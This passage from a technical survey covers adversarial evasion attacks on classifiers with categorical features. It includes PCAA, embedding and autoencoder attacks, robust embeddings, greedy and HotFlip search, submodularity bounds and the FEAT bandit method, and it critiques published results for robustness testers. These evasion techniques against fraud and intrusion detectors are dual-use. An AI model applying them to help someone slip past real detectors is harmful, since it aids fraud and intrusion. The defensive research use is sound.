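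x′ⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp((log πₖ + gₖ) / τ)

The noise gⱼ comes from the Gumbel distribution, so choosing the category with the largest log πⱼ + gⱼ is the same as drawing a category from π. The softmax replaces this hard choice with a smooth one that gradients can pass through.

For A and B with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the logarithms are −0.36 and −1.20. If the noise is −0.2 for A and 1.1 for B, the totals are −0.56 and −0.10, and the draw is B. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives B a value of 0.61, so the model receives a mixture of A and B. At 0.1 it gives B 0.99, which is nearly one-hot, but low temperatures make the gradients vary more from draw to draw.

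At each iteration, PCAA averages the gradients over several draws, subtracts the gradient of the penalty and updates π. It stores the probabilities without normalising them and keeps each value between 0 and a constant C. The published pseudocode takes the maximum of the new value and C, which would raise every smaller value to C and contradict the stated range. An implementation has to cap the values at C and keep them positive.

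The gradient search still runs the model on fractional records, and only the final draws have one complete category per feature. The learned probabilities can therefore be misleading if the model behaves differently on mixtures of categories. Xu and colleagues repeated the search for several values of the allowance ζ, drew 100 records for each, and counted a success if any draw fooled the model within the budget.

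### PCAA compared with search

The main test used the intrusion reports with 20 log entries and 1,103 possible values per entry. The table shows success rates, counting only valid records, and average time in seconds. The exhaustive baseline is the brute-force search described earlier, which selects only as many features as the budget allows. The greedy baselines set the selected features one at a time.

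| Changes allowed | Exhaustive on selected features | Greedy | Gradient-guided greedy | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.1% (38.5) | 66.1% (35.4) | 41.5% (2.1) | 67.6% (14.0) |
| 2 | 81.2% (2,028) | 71.3% (38.1) | 63.7% (2.0) | 80.5% (13.8) |
| 3 | over 10 hours | 79.4% (39.9) | 70.8% (2.9) | 88.4% (13.0) |
| 4 | over 10 hours | 85.3% (41.5) | 75.9% (3.7) | 93.7% (12.2) |
| 5 | over 10 hours | 91.2% (43.2) | 82.4% (4.6) | 96.6% (14.6) |

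With two changes, PCAA nearly matches the exhaustive baseline in less than a hundredth of the time. Its running time barely depends on the budget, because a larger budget doesn't add model runs to an iteration.

The exhaustive baseline is not an upper limit, because it would miss a better attack on a pair of features it doesn't try. With two changes, it tries all values for only one of the 190 pairs, which covers about half a percent of the possible records.

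PCAA's lead at one change is harder to explain. The baseline tries all 22,040 single-feature swaps to select the most influential feature, so no attack should be able to beat it. PCAA may lead because the two methods count success differently. The baseline returns the record with the highest loss, while PCAA succeeds if any of its draws is misclassified.

With three classes, as in these data, the swap with the highest loss can fail to change the prediction when another swap succeeds. Suppose one swap gives the correct class a probability of 0.36 and the others 0.33 and 0.31, while another swap gives them 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. The first has the higher loss, since 0.36 is less than 0.40, but only the second causes a misclassification. A search that keeps just the highest-loss record would miss the second swap, so a tester should check the prediction for every candidate.

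PCAA also has less of an advantage when features have few categories. Xu and colleagues tested it on gene fragments with 60 positions and five possible values at each. With three changes, the exhaustive baseline succeeded in 86.6% of cases and took 1.4 seconds, while PCAA succeeded in 86.1% and took 3.2 seconds. Many tables have columns with this few categories, and trying the values directly may be the better choice for them.

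PCAA's results also seem to depend on the settings. On news articles with four changes allowed, PCAA succeeded in 84.7% of cases and the exhaustive baseline in 83.1%. In a separate test of defences on the same articles, the baseline again reached 83.1% against the undefended model, but PCAA reached only 80.8%. The other search attacks also scored almost the same in both tests, so the number of changes allowed was evidently the same. Xu and colleagues don't explain PCAA's drop, but fewer allowances or fewer draws in the second test could account for it.

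In that test, training a model on examples generated with PCAA cut the success rate of the exhaustive baseline to 50.7%, so the training helped against an attack that works differently. It also raised the error rate on unaltered articles from 8.7% to 14.6%.

These tests don't show how well PCAA works on a typical table. Bao and colleagues describe the intrusion reports as sequences of log entries, and the other datasets contain text and gene fragments. In each dataset, every position takes the same kind of value, and there are no numeric columns. A loan application also includes numbers, such as income and number of children, which PCAA has no rule for changing. A tester could combine category probabilities with a continuous copy of the numeric columns, but would need to set separate limits for the two parts.

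Independent draws cause a further problem when columns depend on each other. Suppose the model misclassifies both TCP with SSH and UDP with DNS, which are possible combinations of protocol and service. If PCAA gives each protocol and each service a probability of 0.5, a quarter of its draws combine UDP with SSH. That combination is impossible, so those draws are useless even though they are correctly encoded. Treating protocol and service as one feature, with only the possible pairs as categories, avoids this but makes the list of categories longer.

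## Searching in a learned embedding space

PCAA and TabPGD choose among the categories themselves. Other methods search among embeddings, which gradient steps can change continuously. "Embedding" has three meanings in this section. Many neural networks have an embedding layer that represents each category as a vector, and an attacker with white-box access can shift these vectors. An attacker can also train an encoder that turns a whole record into a single vector. A defender can train the category vectors so that swaps within an attacker's budget have little effect.

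### Moving the vector of one category

The simplest attack on an embedding layer shifts the current category's vector in the direction that increases the loss, then picks the category whose vector is closest to the shifted one. This second step, called nearest-category decoding, always gives a valid category, but not necessarily the one that increases the loss most.

Suppose a service has the vector (e₁, e₂), a model adds e₁ + 0.1 · e₂ to its score for that service, and the attacker wants to lower the score. The vectors in this example are invented.

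| Service | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| ftp (current) | −0.4, 0.7 | −0.33 |
| dns | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.65 |
| http | −0.9, 1.3 | −0.77 |
| smtp | −0.2, 0.0 | −0.20 |

The best swap is http, which lowers the score by 0.44. FGSM uses only the signs of the derivatives. Both are positive, so it subtracts the same amount from both coordinates. A step of 0.8 leads to (−1.2, −0.1), where the contribution is −1.21. The nearest service is smtp, at a distance of 1.00, compared with 1.13 for ftp and 1.43 for http. Decoding to smtp gives a contribution of −0.20, so the attack raises the score instead of lowering it.

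A step of 0.2 leads to (−0.6, 0.5) and a contribution of −0.55. This point is still much closer to ftp than to any other service, so decoding returns ftp and the input is unchanged. The points closer to ftp than to any other service form ftp's cell. In this direction, the vector leaves the cell only after a step of more than 0.53.

Using the gradient itself instead of its signs avoids the first failure here. Subtracting 0.8 times the gradient (1, 0.1) gives (−1.2, 0.62), and the nearest service is http. In a linear model this kind of step can never pick a worse category. If w is the gradient and the vector moves from e to e − t · w, another category c is closer than e only if

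w · (c − e) < −‖c − e‖² / (2t)

The left side is the exact effect of the swap on the score, and the right side is negative. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so there is no such guarantee.

The product w · (c − e) in the same formula is the swap gain computed earlier from one-hot coordinates, with the sign reversed. Its values are −0.44 for http, +0.13 for smtp and +0.98 for dns. A tester who has the gradient can rank all the categories by this product without computing distances or decoding.

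In practice, changes to an embedding can also be too small for a vector to leave its cell. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of a small language model for changes of up to 0.001 or 0.002 in each embedding coordinate. The largest coordinate difference between the closest two of the model's 30,522 word vectors is 0.030, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper deliberately studies continuous changes, so its guarantees don't cover any word swap. If a tester set a similarly small radius for a categorical feature, the category would never change and every model would appear perfectly robust.

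In the text attack *SemAttack* (2022), which chooses the closest word from a list of similar ones, most words stay the same after decoding. By contrast, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises Gong and colleagues' 2018 nearest-neighbour method for replacing every word and producing nonsense. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts movement to directions that point from the current word towards other words. This helps keep the vector out of empty regions, but it can still stop before it reaches another word.

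### Merchant codes in bank transactions

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tried nearest-category decoding on a real categorical feature, the merchant code of a card payment. Their models use a client's sequence of payments to predict, for example, the client's age group or whether they will default. The attack picks a random payment, moves the vector of its merchant code with FGSM, and replaces the code with the one whose vector is closest to the result. If one replacement isn't enough to change the prediction, the attack continues with another payment.

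The table shows the share of predictions that changed, with the average number of altered payments in brackets. In the last column, the attacker used a substitute model trained on different clients.

| Task | Average payments per client | Full access | Substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 86 | 100% (2.5) | 51% (1.8) |
| Age group, second dataset | 43 | 99% (2.4) | 79% (3.5) |
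| Client leaves the bank | 48 | 91% (6.5) | 53% (8.7) |
| Loan default | 268 | 98% (8.4) | 33% (8.4) |

Decoding to the nearest code can work well if the attack is allowed to retry at other positions. The results were comparable to those of a greedy search that tried the codes by brute force. Because a client can't rewrite past payments, the team also tested attacks that only add new ones.

On the first dataset, the codes inserted in successful attacks made up only 15% of the 187 available, or about 28. The share fell to 8% when the attack could only append payments. A tester can use a list of these codes to find the categories on which the model relies too heavily.

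### A surrogate model with its own encoder

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, embed the whole record. They call an altered record consistent if its probability, given its class, is above a threshold, and they also require that certain features stay fixed, such as a patient's blood type. The attacker has the training data but needs no gradients from the target model. The method works as follows:

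1. **Train an encoder.** The training compares three records at a time, two from the same class and one from another, and pulls the vectors of the first two together while pushing the third away. The resulting vectors have between four and 20 coordinates.
2. **Build a surrogate model.** Freeze the encoder and train a single-layer classifier on its output. Encoder and classifier together form a neural network that imitates the target.
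3. **Choose a feature.** Among the features that may change, pick the one with the largest gradient in the surrogate. Each feature gets only one turn.
4. **Compute the change.** Adjust all the chosen features so that the surrogate gets the record wrong while the record's vector stays close to its original position.
5. **Return to allowed values.** Move every feature to a value that exists in its column. If the surrogate is still right, go back to step 3.

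The gradient therefore changes the features themselves. The embedding only shapes the gradient and supplies a distance, so no decoder is necessary.

They attacked 500 records from each of three datasets: loan applications, intensive care patients and Airbnb listings. The first two involve classification tasks. In the third, the model predicts the logarithm of the price, and an attack succeeds if the prediction is off by more than 0.75.

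| Dataset | Features (fixed) | Success on surrogate | Features changed | Of these, categorical | Success on boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 52 (22) | 98.2% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 38.3% |
| Intensive care | 126 (81) | 94.4% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 27.0% |
| Airbnb | 157 (48) | 99.8% | 5.3 | 4.3 | 14.4% |

Mathov and colleagues conclude that models for tabular data are as vulnerable as those for images. This was true of their surrogate model, but most of the attacks failed against the tree models usually used for such data. Choosing features by their importance in the target model raised the success rates against boosted trees to between 30% and 44%, but this requires knowledge of the target that the original version did not need.

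Step 5 also does not fully meet the definition of consistency because it checks each feature separately, as Mathov and colleagues acknowledge. Two values that are allowed individually may still form an impossible pair. They also stored categories as consecutive integers, so a small step from one category reaches only its neighbours in an arbitrary order.

### An attack through an autoencoder

Another approach changes the embedding of the whole record and then converts the result back into a record, which requires a decoder as well as an encoder. *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) does this for sequences of words, payments and medical visits. The main difficulty is that the decoded record can differ from the original in many places. In one example, the headline "determined jones jumps into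 finals" became "ibm music jumps into match", with three of five words replaced. The attack penalises the number of changes, but it uses a learned estimate of that number with an average error of 0.15 of the sequence length, or 1.5 payments in a sequence of ten.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* applies the idea to tables with both numerical and categorical columns. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short vector z and then reconstructs it from z. Embedding layers process the categories, ordinary layers process the numbers, and shared layers combine the results into the 8 or 16 coordinates of z. The training loss has four parts: the squared error on the numbers, the cross-entropy on the categories, a term that keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, and the error of a small classifier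 that predicts the class from z.

To attack a record, the method encodes it and searches for a small shift δ that minimises

λ · max(score of the correct class − best other score + κ, 0) + ‖δ‖²

where κ is an optional safety margin and λ weighs success against distance. At each of up to 300 steps, it decodes z + δ, runs the target model and follows the gradient. The decoder outputs a probability for each category, and the final record takes the likeliest one in every feature. The search itself needs smooth outputs, so a rounding gap can open at this last step, in integer columns as well as in categorical features.

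The paper's main measure is the in-distribution success rate:

success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

An altered record counts as an outlier if its vector is too far from those of the training data, measured by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the coordinates. The table compares the attack with PGD on an ordinary neural network. PGD could change the encoded inputs by up to 0.5. The table also shows how many categories the autoencoder reproduced correctly without any attack.

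| Dataset | Categories reproduced | PGD: success | PGD: in distribution | Autoencoder: success | Autoencoder: in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 98.6% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 95.5% | 96.8% | 0% | 98.0% | 80.6% |
| German credit | 73.9% | 89.5% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 99.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| Forest cover | 99.99% | 95.0% | 0% | 88.7% | 56.7% |
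| Handwritten digits | none | 85.4% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% |

The autoencoder attack wins on this measure on five of the six datasets, though only narrowly on the digits. It does much worse than PGD on German credit, which has only 1,000 records for training and testing combined.

The comparison favours the autoencoder because it measures outliers in the same space in which the attack keeps δ small. The formula also multiplies the two rates, which gives the share of successful, inconspicuous records only if success and outlier status are independent. If half the attacks succeed and exactly those are outliers, the formula gives 25%, but the true share is 0%. As printed, the outlier test also compares the distance with a cut-off meant for the squared distance. With 16 coordinates, that cut-off is 26.3, but it should be 5.1. If the code does the same, it misses many outliers.

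### What reconstruction does to untouched features

The decoder rebuilds the entire record, so features can change even when δ is zero. On German credit, the autoencoder gets 26% of the categories wrong, or almost three of the 11 categorical features per record. If the errors were independent, about 4% of German credit records would keep all their categories, compared with 90% of Adult records.

Numeric values are even harder to preserve, because a decoder that outputs real numbers rarely reproduces a value exactly. On Adult, which has four numeric columns, the attack changed 4.7 of 12 features on average, and inexact reconstruction may account for much of this. Penalizing the number or size of the changes barely reduced the count, although the strongest penalty cut the success rate from 51% to 29%. The researchers also tried to undo unnecessary changes afterwards, but this reduced the count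 for only one combination of dataset and model. They conclude that most of the changes are essential to the attack.

A tester can separate the two effects by first decoding z without a shift. If the model already misclassifies this reconstruction, the latent search didn't cause the error. Otherwise, the tester can decode z with the shift, copy only the features that differ between the two decoded versions into the original record, and run the model again. Features that the attacker can't alter also keep their original values, as long as the tester never copies them. The attack may no longer work after this repair, in which case it has to be counted as a failure.

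### Does staying near the data make a record valid?

A decoder that chooses each category separately can produce impossible pairs, as PCAA's independent draws can. Suppose z has one coordinate, and real records lie near −1 (TCP with SSH) and near +1 (UDP with DNS). If the decoder switches the protocol at −0.1 and the service at +0.1, every point between those two values decodes to UDP with SSH, an invalid pair on the path between valid records.

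Tests of generators, which learn a table's distribution and produce new rows, show how common such errors are. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) checked five generators against known rules, such as that a patient's highest haemoglobin value can't be below the lowest. For TVAE, a variational autoencoder, the share of rows that broke a rule ranged from 3% on phishing addresses to 99.9% on hospital data.

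Generators also break rules that link categories to other values. In the Adult data, each of the 16 education labels corresponds to one number of years. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) reports that three recent generators broke this rule in 0.009%, 0.19% and 61% of rows. The worst generator produced 16 distinct label-year pairs, the same number as in the real data, so counting pairs would not have revealed the errors. In *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026), all seven tested generators produced impossible pairs of categories for a cancer registry.

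These generators create rows from scratch, but an attack starts from a real record. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, therefore turned four generators into attacks and counted only successes that stayed close to the original and obeyed the rules. They found that learning the distribution did not replace checking the rules. Against one neural network, the TVAE attack had success rates of 0%, 0%, 18% and 6% on four datasets, below the model's ordinary error rate on each. Adding a layer that repairs broken rules raised the best result to 60%, but a genetic search reached between 45% and 99%.

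Records can obey the rules and still be easy to tell from real ones. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish TVAE's rows from real rows. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.892 for standard TVAE and 0.898 when it had a built-in layer that enforced every rule.

There is some evidence that learned distributions help attackers avoid detection. In the tests on bank payments, a detector recognised sequences altered by FGSM with 95% accuracy on two of the four datasets. When the replacement codes came from a model of normal sequences, its accuracy on those two datasets was 62% and below 50%, where 50% is guessing. But when the same kind of model supplied payments for the end of the sequence, detection was at least 97% accurate on all four datasets, because the payments' position made them detectable even though their values were plausible.

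In a robustness test, an autoencoder is best used to propose candidates, which are then checked separately. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) describes one way to obtain the rules for these checks. A language model generates rules, and a program keeps only those that hold in at least 99.5% of the real rows they apply to. For categories, a rule lists the values one column may take, given the values of others.

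### Universal robust embeddings

Defenders can use embeddings to hide dangerous swaps from a model. In 2023, Kireev and colleagues trained category vectors with a neural network and then handed them to tree models, which have no gradients for adversarial training. The procedure has three stages:

1. **Train the vectors against attacks.** The training alternates between two steps. In one, the later layers of the network learn from unaltered records. In the other, only the embedding vectors learn, from records that Cat-PGD has attacked within a cost budget.
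2. **Merge close vectors.** Categories whose vectors lie within a certain distance form a cluster, and all of them receive the cluster's average vector.
3. **Train the trees as usual** on the merged vectors.

The merging is essential because a tree can split between any two different numbers. If Gmail has the value 0.30 and Hotmail 0.31, a split at 0.305 separates them. Once both have the value 0.305, no split can separate them, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the prediction.

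The table shows accuracy on unaltered records, then accuracy under attack. The attacker could spend $10 on card payments, $1 on bank account applications and $100 on simulated card purchases. LightGBM is a library for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Random forest | With robust embeddings | LightGBM | With robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 83.6 / 48.0 | 81.0 / 81.0 | 81.2 / 53.9 | 79.3 / 78.5 |
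| Account applications | 72.3 / 42.8 | 65.8 / 65.8 | 74.1 / 49.2 | 68.1 / 67.5 |
| Simulated purchases | 78.0 / 55.2 | 73.4 / 66.7 | 83.1 / 69.9 | 79.6 / 72.5 |

Half of the records are fraudulent, and the attacker alters only those. If the random forest is equally accurate on honest and fraudulent payments without an attack, an accuracy of 48% under attack means that it catches only about one fraud in eight. With robust embeddings, its accuracy on the first two datasets is the same with and without an attack, most likely because the merging hid nearly every swap within the attacker's budget.

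The protection lowers accuracy on unaltered records by two to seven percentage points. The gain for LightGBM on the simulated purchases is less than three points.

In a test with very small boosted trees on the account applications, moderate merging of categories raised the accuracy under attack from 48.3% to 70.9%. The same setting gave 53.3% with vectors from ordinary adversarial training of the whole network and 44.7% with random vectors, so merging arbitrary categories would not have worked.

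A category swap is dangerous when it is cheap and the model treats the two categories differently. Distance in an ordinary embedding reflects only the difference in treatment. In the card data, a Hotmail address costs $0.12, while an EarthLink address requires an internet contract for about $50, and some domains no longer accept new users. A model can safely treat an unobtainable domain as a sign of honesty, but not one that anybody can buy for a few cents. Accordingly, the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks dropped steeply at budgets below $1, levelled off, and fell again once the attacker could afford the more expensive addresses.

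Merging ignores that these prices depend on the direction of the swap. An attacker can easily move from a closed domain to Gmail but cannot do the reverse. If both end up in one cluster, the model can no longer use the closed domain as evidence, even though no attacker could have forged it. A tester should therefore look up the price of each swap in the direction the attacker needs and try the affordable ones on the finished model.

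## Greedy search over category values

Trying category values directly avoids both rounding gaps and decoding errors, because every input that the classifier receives is a valid record. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Greedy search avoids most of them by choosing one swap at a time:

1. Make every allowed single swap in the current record and run the classifier on each result.
2. Stop if the classifier gets one of the results wrong.
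3. Otherwise keep the most helpful swap and return to step 1, until the budget is used up.

With n features of d categories each, the first round takes n(d − 1) model runs. The Adult census data have eight categorical features with 99 categories in total, so a round takes 91 runs. For the intrusion reports, the first round takes 22,040 runs, and five rounds take 99,180 if the attack never changes the same feature twice. Testing every record with exactly five changes would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ runs. The search can also change integer columns if the tester supplies a list of values to try.

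The best measure of how much a swap helps the attack is the margin, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. With three or more classes, ranking swaps by the loss instead can miss a successful one, as in the comparison between PCAA and exhaustive search above.

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a greedy attack on text classifiers that reduced a character-based network's accuracy to that of random guessing by changing only five characters. The attack saves queries by first selecting the k most influential features and then searching only among those. This takes about nd + kd runs by Xu and colleagues' formula, or 27,600 for five changes to an intrusion report. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it succeeded less often than PCAA at every budget. It measures influence on the original record, so it can discard a feature that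 matters only after another swap.

### HotFlip's estimate

With white-box access, an attacker can estimate the effect of every swap from one forward and one backward pass through the network, instead of the 22,040 model runs otherwise needed to rank the first swaps in an intrusion report. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for replacing characters in text. It represents a swap as a vector v with −1 at the current category, +1 at the new one and 0 everywhere else. The product ∇L · v approximates the change in the loss. This product is the partial derivative for the new category minus the one for the current category, which is the same swap gain used earlier to adapt the bit attacks to one-hot groups.

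Ebrahimi and colleagues combined the estimate with beam search, which keeps the b best partial attacks after each round instead of only one. With a beam of ten and five changes, this takes at most 50 forward and 50 backward passes, whereas computing the exact loss of every swap would take about 1.1 million model runs. The beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of news articles, even when success required the classifier to give the wrong class a confidence of at least 0.9. Greedy search did worse, particularly when high confidence was required.

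The estimate can be wrong because a swap moves the input far from the current record. In the invented example below, the current category is A, and b, c and d are the coordinates of three alternative categories. All three coordinates start at 0, and a swap sets one of them to 1.

| Swap | Term in the loss | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | max(0, 2b − 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| A to C | 0.3c | 0.3 | 0.3 |
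| A to D | d − 3 · max(0, d − 0.5) | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The gradient ranks D first, although swapping in D makes the attack worse, and ranks B last, although B is the best choice. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with 0, contain many kinks that can cause such errors. The attacker can catch the error with D by running the model on the few best-ranked swaps before accepting one, but will still miss B unless the list is long enough to include it.

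Lei and colleagues measured how much the estimate loses on its own. They attacked a convolutional network for text by replacing up to 20% of the words. One method chose all replacements from the estimate at the original text, and another was ordinary greedy search with the classifier's actual scores. Their own method used the gradient only to pick five words per round and then tried combinations of replacements for them. These are the success rates:

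| Method | News | Emails | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy with actual scores | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient picks words, scores pick replacements | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The combined method also took only 13 to 37% of the time of ordinary greedy search. Part of its lead may come from noise in the network's scores, because the network, unusually, kept switching off a random 5% of its units while classifying. Lei and colleagues suggest that the effect of a single word was hard to distinguish from this noise. Replacing five words at once produced a clearer signal. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, gradient guidance made greedy search faster but less successful at every budget.

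Trying combinations also takes much more computation when features have many categories. Keeping or replacing each of five words, with 15 alternatives per word, allows 16⁵, or about a million, combinations. Five entries in an intrusion report allow more than 10¹⁵, so a tester would have to work on one or two features at a time.

HotFlip's estimate also takes little enough computation to use in adversarial training. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the best-ranked swaps all at once to each training text, which lowered the success rate of their beam search attack from 98.2% to 69.3%. Training with noise in the embeddings lowered it only to 87.4%.

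### Swaps that work only together

Even with exact scores, greedy search can miss an attack whose individual swaps look harmful. Suppose the attacker wants to push the score of a network connection below 0 and may change two features:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| New protocol | 0.7 |
| New service | 0.6 |
| New protocol and new service | −0.4 |

Changing either the service or the protocol alone makes the record look more suspicious, but changing both evades detection. A greedy search that accepts only improvements stops immediately and reports that the record is safe. A search that must make a change in every round would change the service first and then the protocol.

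This no longer works if another swap looks better at first. Suppose a new connection state always lowers the score by 0.1. Greedy search chooses it first, for a score of 0.4. Adding the new service next raises the score to 0.5, and adding the new protocol instead raises it to 0.6, so the attack fails within two changes. With a beam of two, the search also keeps the second-best first swap, the new service, and then finds the successful pair.

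On small tables, a tester can avoid the problem by trying every pair of swaps. Adult's eight categorical features allow at most 3,623 pairs, no matter how the 99 categories are distributed among them. The intrusion reports allow far too many pairs to try, so a tester needs a heuristic there.

### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Greedy search has a guarantee if the swaps don't reinforce each other in this way. Let f(S) be the largest improvement that the attacker can achieve by changing only features in the set S. He may leave any of them unchanged, so adding a feature to S never lowers f. Mathematicians call such a function monotone. It is submodular if the gain from adding a feature i never grows as the set becomes larger:

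f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) whenever T contains S

In the failed example, letting the attacker change only the protocol does not lower the score. If the attacker can already change the service, also allowing protocol changes lets the score fall from 0.5 to −0.4, a gain of 0.9. The same option adds more when the attacker already has another, so f is not submodular.

For a monotone submodular f that starts at 0, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement. In each round, the gains from adding each of the best attack's features separately to the current set sum to at least the remaining gap between the current set's value and the best attack's. The best attack has at most k features, so one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap, and greedy search picks a feature at least as good. After k rounds, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original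 size, which is always below 1/e. For k = 2, this bound is a quarter, so greedy search achieves at least 75% of the best possible improvement.

The 63% applies to the reduction in the score, not to the share of attacks that succeed. If a record scores 0.9 and the best attack lowers the score by 1.2, greedy search is guaranteed a reduction of only 0.76. That reduction would leave the score at 0.14, and the attack would fail. The guarantee can also prove that a record is safe. If greedy search lowers the same record's score by only 0.5, no attack with the same budget can lower it by more than 0.5 / 0.632 ≈ 0.79, which is not enough to change the prediction.

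The proof also assumes that the attacker can calculate f(S) exactly, which requires trying every combination of values for the features in S. The basic algorithm keeps its earlier choices fixed, so the 63% guarantee does not directly apply to it.

### Why real classifiers rarely qualify

Lei and colleagues tried to show that two kinds of text classifiers are submodular. Their first theorem covers convolutional networks with non-overlapping windows, nonnegative output weights and no dropout or softmax layer, and it applies only to replacements that raise the output of every filter. The second covers recurrent networks with a single-number hidden state, positive weights and a concave activation.

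Neither theorem covers the models attacked in the experiments, because the convolutional network used dropout and the recurrent network had 512 hidden units. The second theorem also requires a concave activation function, which excludes common choices: ReLU is convex, and the sigmoid is concave only for positive inputs.

The first theorem also fails as stated when a window contains more than one word. Suppose a filter outputs 0 for one window of two words and 1.5 for another, and the network keeps the larger value. Replacing either word in the first window raises that window's output by 1, so the maximum stays at 1.5. Replacing both words raises the maximum to 2. The second replacement therefore raises the maximum more than the first, as in the example with the protocol and the service.

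Tabular classifiers can benefit from learning such combinations. A detector may flag a protocol as suspicious with one service but not with another, and a decision tree tests several columns in succession. Bao and colleagues point out that strict submodularity would require all the classifier's parameters to be positive, which they consider unrealistic.

Weak submodularity is a more flexible condition. It uses a ratio γ between 0 and 1, chosen so that for every set S and every group of additional features

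sum of their individual gains ≥ γ · their joint gain

Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best improvement. This lower bound is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 0% for γ = 0. In the example with the protocol and the service, both individual gains are 0 and the joint gain is 0.9, so γ is 0.

In *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) used this theory to study when a classifier can be attacked successfully. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) argued that greedy exploration can assess the robustness of any sufficiently smooth classifier.

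The guarantee for smooth classifiers can be weak. If the loss curves upward, the bound that Bao and colleagues derive for γ is

(g + m · s/2) / (g + M · s/2)

where g is the length of the gradient for the changed features, s is the number of changes, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvature. For g = 1, m = 0.1, M = 2 and five changes, γ is at least 0.21, which guarantees 19% of the best improvement. If the loss curves downward, their bound is positive only when the gradient is large enough compared with the curvature, which they assume. A tester would also have to know the curvature of the network between distant records, which is hard to calculate. The theory therefore helps explain why greedy search often works, but it rarely proves anything about a particular record.

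### Forward stepwise greedy search

Forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS) can undo earlier changes. In each round, it combines every new swap with every subset of the changes made so far and keeps the best combination. *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) includes it in a robustness test that needs only the classifier's scores.

In the example with the distracting connection state, FSGS first selects the new state and then the new service. In the third round, it tests the new protocol with every subset of those two changes and finds that the protocol and service together succeed. The final record has only two changes, although the search considered three features. The published pseudocode allows the full budget of earlier changes plus the new one, so a tester has to lower that limit by one to stay within the budget.

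The price is that the number of subsets doubles with every round. Bao and colleagues give the cost as

N · M + (N − 1) · M · 2 + (N − 2) · M · 4 + …

for N features with M values each. Five rounds on an intrusion report would take about 576,000 model runs, almost six times as many as basic greedy search. *AdvCat* also includes a cheaper version that considers only a random selection of features in each round.

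OMPGS, which Bao and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues, uses the gradient instead of chance to choose which features to search. OMP stands for orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that builds a solution by repeatedly adding the most promising element. In each round, OMPGS runs the stepwise search only on the L features with the largest gradients. This removes most of the features from the search, but the number of subsets still doubles each round.

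### FEAT: features as arms of a bandit

Bao and colleagues designed FEAT to avoid this doubling. It treats choosing a feature as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. He learns about only one machine from each pull of an arm, so he has to divide his pulls between machines that have paid well and those he has barely tried. In FEAT, each feature is an arm, and changing it is a pull.

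The attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current record and select the L features with the largest values.
2. Change each of them once and record the reward, which is the margin plus 1. The reward lies between 0 and 2, and a value above 1 means that the classifier is wrong.
3. Calculate a confidence bound for each feature, change the feature with the highest bound and update its reward. Repeat this τ times.
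4. Discard the collected statistics and return to step 1, until the budget or the time limit is reached.

The confidence bound for feature l after t rounds is

Bₗ = mean reward + √(α · variance · log t / tₗ) + log t / tₗ

where tₗ is the number of times the attack has tried the feature. The last two terms are a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks the more often the attack tries the feature. Suppose that after two rounds, one feature has a mean reward of 0.9 from two attempts and another has 0.7 from one. If the variances are negligible, the bounds are 0.9 + 0.35 = 1.25 and 0.7 + 0.69 = 1.39, so FEAT tries the second feature next. The parameter α controls how much varying rewards add to the bonus.

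This rule assumes stationarity, meaning that each feature's rewards follow the same distribution throughout the search. An attack violates this assumption because each change to the record alters the effect of later changes. In the example above, the new protocol is a bad choice until the attacker changes the service, and then it is the best one. FEAT restarts its statistics every τ rounds to reduce this problem. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the rewards are stable enough between restarts, but report that the rewards of the ten most sensitive features varied by less than 1% of their mean over a few consecutive rounds. This supports the assumption for features that are influential on their own, but the test leaves out features that become important only in combination.

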